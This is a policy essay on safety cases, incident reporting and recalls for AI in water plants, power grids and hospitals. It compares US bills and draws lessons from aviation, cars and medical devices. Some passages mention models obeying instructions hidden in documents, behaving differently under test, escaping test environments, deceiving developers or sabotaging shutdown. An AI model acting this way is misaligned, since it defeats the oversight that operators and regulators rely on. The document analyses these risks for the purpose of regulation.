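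A second analyser, with an alarm whenever the two disagree, greatly reduces the risk of a breach. But if both draw water through the same pipe, dirt in it can cause both to give false readings. If 5% of false readings affect both analysers, the plant would breach the limit about once in 48 years. That is still too often, and the shared proportion has to fall below about 2.4%. The operator could never show this from the plant's own records, because two analysers would produce only about ten faults in a decade. The operator has to give each analyser its own pipe and a different method of measurement, and argue from that design.

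None of this required a better AI, which is typical of a useful safety case and the main reason to ask for one. If the town had relied on a test score for the model, it would have looked for problems in the wrong place.

### When the paperwork passes and the system fails

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The pipe had been a hazard for decades, and BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire.

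Haddon-Cave called the production of that safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet the Ministry of Defence accepted the work as complete, and QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to object. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. He suggested renaming the document a "risk case" so that its writers would look for dangers.

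A new name probably wouldn't achieve much alone. Paying someone to attack the argument, and judging them by the flaws they find, would help more. At the water plant, the reviewer would be told to work out how the AI could make the town ill. A reviewer who started there would get to the analyser fairly quickly, while one told to show that the dosing system is safe might spend a month going over favourable test results.

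The Boeing 737 MAX was subject to a much stricter regime, yet two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail. It also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

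The FAA approves aircraft but delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf. It had delegated the approval of MCAS's safety analysis to Boeing, and FAA engineers never had a full picture of the more powerful version of the system. Boeing had therefore in effect certified its own assumption about pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA itself to review assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates critical features, and gives it a say in who does the delegated work. The pressure to delegate continues, and in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final sign-offs on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

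Approval is still useful. US airlines went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and certification deserves some of the credit. But in both cases the reviewers checked the wrong thing or left the checking to the company. An AI agency with 50 examiners would have to delegate even more than the FAA does. It should at least test for itself the assumptions about how people will respond, since these are cheap to test and companies tend to be optimistic about them.

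### From self-certification to licensing in Congress

S. 3312, the 2023 bill from Senators Thune and Klobuchar, would have regulated critical-impact AI much as the law regulates cars, and some of its wording closely follows the car-safety statute. Standards would have to be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms", and each organisation would certify its own compliance. Under the Senate text, an organisation would have to assess its system's risks at least 30 days before making it publicly available, but would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to submit a report. The Commerce Department might therefore first see the report 60 days after release, and it could not block the release based on the report. A utility that builds a controller for its own use might not have to do an advance assessment, because it never makes the controller "publicly available".

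The department could not enforce the certification scheme until it had issued a standard. It first had to set up an advisory committee and write a three-year plan, and a standard would normally take effect at least 180 days after it was issued. Fines were the greater of $300,000 and twice the value of the transaction, and the department could ban deployment only for an intentional violation. S. 3312 also required a developer to tell the organisation deploying its AI about the training data, known limitations and intended uses. That requirement is worth keeping, because the water plant would need all of this information for its safety case.

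The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026, relies on auditors. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside firm to check each year that it has done so. It must also register with the Commerce Department, but the department has no power to refuse registration, so this is not a licence. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier judges the quality of the framework and reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

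Developers can release a model without permission as long as they publish a report on its risks by the day of release. The commerce secretary can suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Provisional orders last 45 days and final ones 90, so the government has to justify the suspension again to keep a model off the market longer.

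A model passes the verifier's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this test means a verifier who expected $200 billion in benefits could accept a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The NRC's goals for reactors instead limit the added risk to people living nearby, regardless of how cheap the electricity is.

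The duty to hire a verifier also starts only after the department has licensed one with room for a client, so an administration that disliked the law could keep it from starting by licensing nobody. The company chooses and pays its own verifier. The bill forbids conflicts of interest, and the department must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it passed turns out to be unacceptable, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But verifiers are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

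Evidence from another field suggests that it matters a great deal who picks the auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own environmental auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than an AI company's judgment, so the effect might be smaller for AI. Still, the experiment is a good argument for the revisions that Trahan published in November, under which the government would assign evaluators and could order a developer to correct a problem. That would make it easier to act on a bad report before there is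 an emergency. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had also pushed for language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Two other bills were proposed at about the same time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and outside checks, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which puts the burden of proof on them. The sponsors had a discussion draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the act with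 Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as the strongest legislation so far. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

Senator Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require providers to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would offer voluntary guidance but could not stop the release, whatever it found. The minimum fine for failing to provide access is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a company spending billions on each model could treat as an ordinary expense. The provider would also have seven days to correct a violation by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access.

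The administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of October, officials had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Developers need the government's goodwill, as they would under licensing, but don't know what they have to prove. Formal licensing would at least give them a standard to meet and a way to appeal a refusal.

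| Proposal | What happens before release | Can the government stop a release? | If the government does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 3312 (2023) | The organisation assesses its own risks | Only after an intentional violation | No standards, so nothing to certify |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer publishes a risk report | By emergency order | The model comes out, and verification may never start |
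| SAFE AI Act | Outside experts check the developer's work | In an emergency | The model probably comes out |
| MONITOR Act | The developer applies for approval | Yes, by refusing | The model stays in the laboratory |
| Warner's bill | The NSA gets 21 days' access | No | The model comes out after 21 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access | Not under the order itself | The model comes out |

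### Delay, secrets and a shortage of examiners

AI companies and their allies object that approval delays useful products. They are right, and when the product is a medical tool, people die because of the delay. Suppose a typical head-scan tool would prevent 100 deaths a year and review takes six months. Review then results in 50 deaths for each good tool it delays. Suppose also that a bad tool would cause 500 deaths a year and go unnoticed for two years, so that review prevents 1,000 deaths by blocking it. Review saves lives overall only if more than about one tool in 21 is that bad. If hospitals would notice a bad tool within two months, the threshold rises to more than one in three.

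Whether to require approval before deployment depends on how common bad products are, how quickly anyone would notice one, and how well the current method works. A town whose operators already dose chlorine competently loses almost nothing by waiting six months for an AI. The case for speed is stronger in hospitals that have no radiologist at night, and a regulator could let them start using an AI early with closer monitoring.

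Companies also worry about trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets developers redact what they publish, but the licensed verifier sees everything it reasonably needs, and officials can demand the verifier's full report. Drug companies have given the FDA their formulas for decades, and federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime. S. 3312 conceded too much. Under one clause, nothing in its assessment section required an organisation to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, which could cover most of what an examiner would want to read. The worry is more justified for Warner's bill, because a copy of a model's weights on a government server is one more copy that could be stolen. The NSA could reduce that risk by running most of its tests on the developer's own machines.

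The strongest objection is the shortage of examiners. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently share this concern, because their bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers exist and how much work they can take on. Demand may jump before supply does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reviewing high-stakes systems would take far more people. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If 1,000 of them a year adopted a dosing AI and each safety case took an examiner ten working days, the reviews would require about 45 examiners. Repeating the full review for every monthly update would require more than 500.

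The FDA's change plans would reduce the work of review, since an examiner reviews the method of updating once. Splitting the review into two parts would reduce it further. The government could approve a dosing product for general use, and each plant would then have to show only that its own pipes, sensors and staff match the conditions of that approval. At two days per plant, about nine examiners could do the work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a third approach for the largest developers. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, and apply hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Resident examiners learn a lot, but they may also grow sympathetic to the people they see every day, as some of Boeing's overseers did.

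Some in the industry would prefer a lighter law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and organisations including Consumer Reports asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They pointed to this summer's incidents as evidence that voluntary transparency is not enough. The incidents show that companies miss dangers in their own models, but not that an auditor would have caught those dangers. That is a reason to test auditors too, by planting known problems for them to find.

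### Whether vetting a model tells a plant anything

Nearly all the bills since S. 3312 focus on the general model, but harm from a high-stakes system occurs in a specific deployment. The verifier's report would be identical for two water plants using the same vetted model, even if the model suggests doses to an operator at one plant and controls the pump at the other, where nobody is on duty after midnight.

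A verifier under the FRONTIER Act looks for catastrophic risks from weapons, crimes a model commits unsupervised, or a model escaping control. It has no reason to check whether the model confuses milligrams per litre with pounds per day. Even a relevant test result has to be interpreted for the plant's conditions. For example, a developer might report that its model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document once in 1,000 attempts. That rate may be reassuring for a chatbot, but an attacker who can send the plant 100 maintenance notes a day would succeed, on average, every ten days.

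Vetting is still useful to the plant. A town of 20,000 people has no way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether someone tampered with it during training, but the developer and a good verifier might. The plant could use their findings in its safety case to support a single claim, that this version of the model has no known tendency to deceive its operators. The plant would have to make all the arguments about chlorine on its own. The claim would lapse when the developer changed the version, so the contract should require the developer to give notice first.

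Warner's bill would let operators of critical infrastructure use a secure test-bed to study how a frontier model affects their systems before its public release, mainly to help them prepare for attacks by such models. This is the most useful idea here, though his 21-day rule gets more attention. With a small change, a group of water utilities could also connect a new model to a simulated plant and test how it manages the chlorine.

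## Incident reporting, monitoring and recall

The water plant's safety case is a set of predictions about its pipes, sensors and staff. Once the AI is dosing chlorine, monitoring helps the operator notice which predictions were wrong. Incident reports let a regulator warn other plants that use the same product, and a recall requires the maker to repair or withdraw it.

### What sets off a report

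A reporting rule has to define "incident" more exactly than the everyday sense of anything that goes wrong, because the events that trigger a report largely determine what the regulator can learn.

| Trigger | Meaning | At the water plant | What the regulator learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | An event that caused harm | Under-treated water makes residents ill | That people got hurt, after it happened |
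| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | An operator's hand sample reveals low chlorine just in time | Which safeguards failed and which one held |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | Both chlorine analysers share one pipe | What might go wrong, but not how often |
| Defect | A fault in the product | An update makes the analyser read too high | That every plant with this analyser has the problem |

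Suppose that each year, nationwide, a faulty update makes people ill at one plant and causes 30 near misses. If only illness triggers a report, the regulator waits a year on average for the first one. If plants must also report near misses, and report half of them, the first report arrives after about 24 days.

### The reporting bills

Three bills would make reporting compulsory, and Senator Warner's would set up a voluntary database.

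| Bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | A model tries to escape human control; theft of its weights; dangerous capabilities in hacking, weapons or AI research; some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | Commerce Department | Exempt from public disclosure, with limits on use against the developer | $2 million a day |
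| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; sabotage of a shutdown; concealment; loss of control | 15 days | Homeland Security Department | Exempt from public disclosure | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Theft of or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; some deception of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary for Congress and the president | $1 million a day |
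| Warner's bill | An event that materially increases danger to life, health, property or the environment, or the risk of an attack on an AI system | None | NIST | Submissions exempt from disclosure; public database with names removed | None |

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act because, according to Targeted News Service, Trahan's 19 November revision was released as a summary, with the bill text to follow. An earlier draft allowed 15 days for reports, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026). None of these bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill cleared by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

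All three compulsory schemes focus on dangerous models and make the companies behind them responsible for reporting. If the control-room agent misread a line number and opened the wrong breaker, and an operator closed it a minute later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would not require a report, because the agent was not trying to evade anyone. The FRONTIER Act would not require one either. The Kill Switch Act might, if somebody decided that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. Warner's U.S. Senate bill has the definition that best fits this incident and directs NIST to prioritize AI in critical infrastructure, but the utility could choose not to report. A sector regulator would have to require the utility to report, since the developer may never learn of the error.

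H.R. 9477 is unusual in covering near misses, but it covers only those where luck or an outsider prevented the harm. If a model gets past three of the developer's safeguards and the fourth stops it, the near-miss clause doesn't apply, though another clause would cover the incident if the model was trying to get past them. For dangers that involve no such attempt, the government would not find out how often only the developer's last safeguard prevented harm.

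Representative Moran describes his bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. To protect companies that report, the bill would bar courts from admitting a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar any government from using the report to regulate that developer. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety, but it isn't clear whether they could do so by regulating the developer.

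The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, so a developer that reports a loss of control may be giving the government evidence for a penalty. A statement from the bill's launch, republished by Capitol Releases, calls July's breakout from a test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a report of such an incident would be confidential. Congress and the president would get a yearly anonymised summary, the first due by January 2028.

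*Congress moves at tech pace* makes a stronger criticism, that the office receiving these reports would have no power to investigate them. The bill requires reports to include little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. H.R. 9477 and the Kill Switch Act both grant subpoena power, though in H.R. 9477 it is for checking that developers obey the reporting law. The essay cites the Cyber Safety Review Board as a warning. The government created the board in 2022 to investigate major hacks but gave it no statutory basis or subpoena power, then dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation.

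Employees often know about a problem before their company admits it. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a safety incident through a confidential channel, but an employee who knew that the company had skipped its annual audit would have no obvious use for a channel meant for incidents. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which slightly overstates the gap. The bill also does not protect employees from being fired for reporting.

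It would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, so a state could require its water plants to report dosing errors even if Congress does not.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a national hub for voluntary incident reporting, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST run a similar program. The private AI Incident Database already lists roughly 1,600 cases. It is useful but relies heavily on news coverage, which does not include minor events such as a breaker that someone recloses after a minute.

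### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA has the most experience with compulsory reporting for AI. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, was running within 30 seconds of impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has since amended the order several times. The version in force from June 2025 gives them five days and no longer requires reports of driverless-car crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injury.

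The first results, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas and 90 in Hondas, and 130 crashes with driverless systems, 62 of them Waymo's. These counts don't show which company's system is more dangerous, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive with the system on. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare companies.

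The reports are better at revealing patterns. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo eventually counted 16 such crashes, none with injuries, and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. It had finished installing the corrected software months earlier, so the recall mostly served to record the repair publicly.

Regulators also depend on companies to report incidents fully. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Video of the crash made the omission fairly easy to prove, but a utility's log of an agent's actions might be much easier to edit than video.

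### The freeway closure

In autumn 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city rides, Fortune reported. Waymo says that no one was hurt and there were no collisions.

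NHTSA's order covers crashes, so it would not have required a report. Police officers saw the problem on the road, in a state that could act without waiting for a collision. If the same cars had entered a closure at night when no one was there, Waymo might have been the only one to know.

The state's bar and Waymo's pause dealt with the immediate danger by taking the cars off freeways, but Waymo's engineers still have to fix the software so that it recognises closed roads. By 30 November, the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A recall without a fix warns people about a defect but doesn't remove it, so restrictions on what the cars do have to provide the protection until the software is ready.

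A fix needs to be checked after it is installed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to find about 20 cases, none of which was a crash. Several happened after Waymo installed an update meant to solve the problem. The cameras let the district check the repair without relying on Waymo.

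Waymo can find every car it needs to repair because it runs the fleet, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which control rooms use it. For a recall of such a model to work, high-stakes operators would have to tell the developer that they depend on it, and the developer would have to keep a list of them. Operators would also need to repeat their own tests after the fix, as after any other update.

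### Medical reports that leave out the AI

The FDA has a better trigger for incident reports than NHTSA. A device maker must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, usually within 30 days, and malfunctions that would probably cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. The malfunction requirement covers many near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, although their staff are most likely to see the malfunctions.

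The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, and it is often impossible to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 to be potentially related to AI, and another 148 contained too little information to decide.

For example, the head-scan tool fails to flag a bleed, and the scan waits three hours before a radiologist reads it correctly. The hospital records a delayed diagnosis on a busy night. Nobody files a report about the software because nobody noticed it was involved. A form with fields for the product, its version, its output and whether staff followed that output would help, but only once someone suspected the tool.

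Recalls are easier to count. The 60 recalled AI devices in the *JAMA Health Forum* study had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. But neither recall records nor injury reports include how often hospitals used the device. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury involving a sinus-surgery navigation system before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed, and surgeons may have used the later version far more, so the rise is a good reason to investigate but can't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous.

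Suppose one tool has 40 incident reports after 8 million scans and another has 10 after 500,000. The rates are 5 and 20 reports per million scans, so the tool with fewer reports has four times the rate. Makers of software that runs on their own servers could easily supply the number of scans, and a regulator could require it every month.

### Looking for failures

A hospital can count the bleeds the head-scan tool missed, without waiting for a complaint, by comparing the tool's flags with the radiologists' final readings. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 200 bleeds a month and the tool normally misses 1% of them, or two. The group investigates whenever it counts six or more misses in a month. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If a new scanner raises the miss rate to 5%, or an average of ten a month, there is about a 93% chance that the first month's misses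 will trigger one.

One hospital with ten bleeds a month would need 20 months to collect 200 cases, so somebody has to pool results across hospitals. The maker is the obvious candidate, but it also has the most to lose if the results are poor. A regulator could require makers to publish the monthly miss rate and to let each hospital check the data it contributed.

Outside researchers have found failures that the reporting system did not reveal. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Its maker, Epic, disputed the findings. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the problem, because they had no way of knowing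 which of their sepsis cases the program should have caught.

The control-room agent is harder to monitor because no one later records the right answer, as a radiologist does. The utility can record how often operators reject the agent's draft orders, but that rate falls both when the agent improves and when operators stop reading carefully. Planted errors, described earlier as a test of reviewers, would help show which has happened.

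### What pilots report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to that failure. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before sharing the report. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

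*Congress moves at tech pace* gives voluntary reporting to NASA much of the credit for how rarely airliners crash. It probably deserves some, but aircraft also gained better engines and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how much reporting has helped. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report, and NASA doesn't know how many near misses go unreported.

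NASA also administers a confidential near-miss reporting system for railways, but getting companies to join has been difficult. A 2026 bill would require the largest freight railways and Amtrak to take part (*House members introduce rail safety bill*, 2026) for two years (*Federal Lawmakers Roll Out New Rail Safety Bill*, 2026). AI developers would have a similar reason to stay out of Warner's database, since a company that reports honestly may look worse than a rival that reports nothing.

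People may also fail to act on data they already have. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come fairly close there. On 85 of those occasions, they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have found the pattern in its own data years earlier.

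### Learning about a disaster that hasn't happened

Incident reporting worked well for Waymo's collisions with gates because there were many of them and no one died. A regional blackout caused by an AI agent might happen once in 50 years on average, in which case there would be a 67% chance of 20 years without one. A regulator who counted only blackouts would have nothing to learn from during that time, and the first report could come after people had died.

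Near misses are the best reply to this objection, because most disasters require several safeguards to fail together. Suppose that agents across the country draft 1,000 dangerous switching orders a year. Each order has to pass an operator, then a simulation, then a limiter on the breaker, and each safeguard lets through one dangerous order in 100. All three then fail together once in 1,000 years on average. If operators grow careless and approve half the dangerous orders, that rises to once in 20 years, but there will probably still be no disaster for a decade or more. The change shows up in the simulation's log within weeks, because the number of dangerous orders that operators approved and the simulation blocked rises from about 10 a year to nearly 500. A reporting rule should therefore require a count of these near misses, whoever owns the safeguard that caught them.

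In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the valve in time. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but these didn't reach operators at other plants. Eighteen months later, the same sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates how likely significant reactor events were to have led to core damage, and studies those above one in a million as precursors. A grid regulator could score an AI agent's near misses in the same way, though its estimates would be rougher because nobody has mapped how such agents fail.

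This method can't warn of a disaster that happens in one step. If the agent, the simulation and the limiter all rely on the same grid data, all three may fail the first time those data are corrupted. The method also assumes that failures remain visible. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes could train a model not to try, or could accidentally train it to try only when nobody is watching. Both would reduce the number of reports, so to find out which had happened, the developer would have to give the model chances to escape that it did not recognise as tests.

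## Why safety rules are hard to write before harm occurs

Safety rules written before an AI system is deployed are written when people know least about how it fails, because incident reports only arrive once the system is in use. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes this problem for technology in general and calls it the dilemma of control: by the time a technology's social effects become apparent, society often depends on it too heavily to control it easily.

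### The argument and its premises

Applied to AI in high-stakes systems, the argument has four premises:

1. A workable rule has to name a hazard and a test for it.
2. Before a system is in wide use, nobody knows most of the ways it can fail.
3. Once it is in wide use, changing it is expensive, and the people who depend on it resist.
4. A mistaken early rule also does lasting damage.

If all four are true, there is no good time to write a rule, because an early one will probably address the wrong hazard and a late one will cost too much or never pass.

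A safety rule can limit harm without predicting its cause. For example, a limit of 100 megawatts on what an AI agent in a grid control room may switch reduces the damage whether the agent misreads a line number, obeys an attacker or fails in a way nobody has thought of. Whoever sets the limit has to know what losing 100 megawatts does to the grid, but not why the agent might cause the loss. The rule still needs a test, but the test can measure the consequence alone. Such a test is harder to write when people disagree about what counts as harm, as they often do over a refusal to pay for medical care.

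The second premise is true of some technologies and false of others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that regulators did well when the technology was new but the kind of harm was familiar. A neural network that sets chlorine doses is new, but engineers have known for about a century what happens when drinking water has too little chlorine. Regulators had much more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm. For example, companies had sold CFC refrigerants for decades before chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys the ozone layer.

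Parson puts AI among the "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many activities with different risks. This suggests assessing the risks of particular systems. The voltage controller can do harm only by choosing a bad setting. The control-room agent is harder to assess, because engineers know what opening a breaker does but not everything that might lead a language model to open one.

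A technology can sometimes be controlled without being fully understood. Nobody can fully analyse how a reactor or an air traffic system might fail, but Parson counts nuclear power and aviation as successes. Both have a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs, competent operators, and several layers of protection. Nearly everyone also accepts that they need strict control. Parson admits that a few decades with few deaths may be too short to judge. A power grid has some of the same advantages, but they weaken when a utility buys its AI agent from a developer that has never run a power plant.

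The third premise should treat software separately from what people have built around it. Software is often easy to change. Months before the formal recall, Waymo had corrected the problem that made its cars hit gates, and Anthropic suspended two models for every customer at once. What people have built around the software is harder to change. A hospital that has stopped employing radiologists at night because it has a head-scan tool can't replace them in a week.

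Controlling a technology after it has spread is usually slow, but it does happen. Parson points out that the United States put millions of polluting cars on the road before it began to control their emissions, and that the controls did catch up. The delay can last decades. American health officials held a conference on the dangers of leaded petrol in 1925, but the country did not end its sale for road cars until 1996.

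Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 illustrates the fourth premise. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead, at first with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the speed limits and a version of the walking requirement still applied when light petrol cars arrived 30 years later. Parliament lifted both for light cars in 1896. The damage from a bad rule depends a great deal on how long the rule takes to change.

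### Why the dilemma doesn't settle when to act

Even if all four premises were true, a regulator could not determine from them whether to act now. Suppose a rule for control-room agents costs utilities $100 million a year and has a 40% chance of addressing the right hazard. Without the rule, there is a 1% chance each year of a blackout that costs $10 billion. If the rule addresses the right hazard, it would halve that chance and save utilities $500 million on refitting their control rooms later. Suppose also that in three years everyone will know what the right rule is.

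Acting now costs $300 million over the three years. A well-aimed rule would save $650 million, of which $150 million is expected blackout damage and $500 million is refitting. The rule has only a 40% chance of being well aimed, so its expected benefit is $260 million, and waiting is slightly better.

If the blackout would cost $20 billion, the expected benefit rises to $320 million and the regulator should act. It should also act in the original case if it can scrap a badly aimed rule after one year instead of three, because the expected cost then falls to $180 million.

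Chesterman (2023), a legal scholar, writes that the question is when to regulate emerging technologies, not whether to. The answer depends on how bad an accident would be, how likely the rule is to be wrong and how fast the regulator can correct it, none of which can be estimated from the dilemma itself.

### What more time would cure

People who want to wait before writing safety rules usually expect the government to know more later. That expectation is reasonable for some of the problems that make the rules hard to write.

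Unknown ways of failing are the best example. If hospitals use a head-scan tool and report its errors, the common ones will show up within months. Rare errors may stay hidden for decades, for the statistical reasons given earlier, and an update to the tool can introduce new failures.

Time alone won't fix the lack of agreed measurements. For example, there is no accepted way to measure how reliably an agent follows switching procedures, and there still won't be one in 2030 unless someone pays engineers to develop it.

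The safety of an AI system depends on its context, and that won't change with time. Data from 1,000 water plants would help a regulator estimate how often a dosing AI fails on average, but someone would have to inspect one town's plant to discover that its two chlorine analysers share a pipe.

Waiting to write AI safety rules may be counterproductive because AI capabilities change quickly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the following year, and lawmakers added such a chapter before passing the law in 2024. A regulator who waits for AI to stop changing so quickly before writing a test could wait a very long time, but a test written for this year's agent may be too easy for next year's.

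Firms may also keep what they know from regulators, however long the regulators wait. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch roughly a decade before the company recalled it in 2014, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A legal duty to disclose the fault would have helped more than waiting another decade.

Time reliably helps with common failures, and with measurement if someone works on it. The other three problems need inspections, disclosure or rules that a regulator can revise quickly.

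### A drug law written after the deaths

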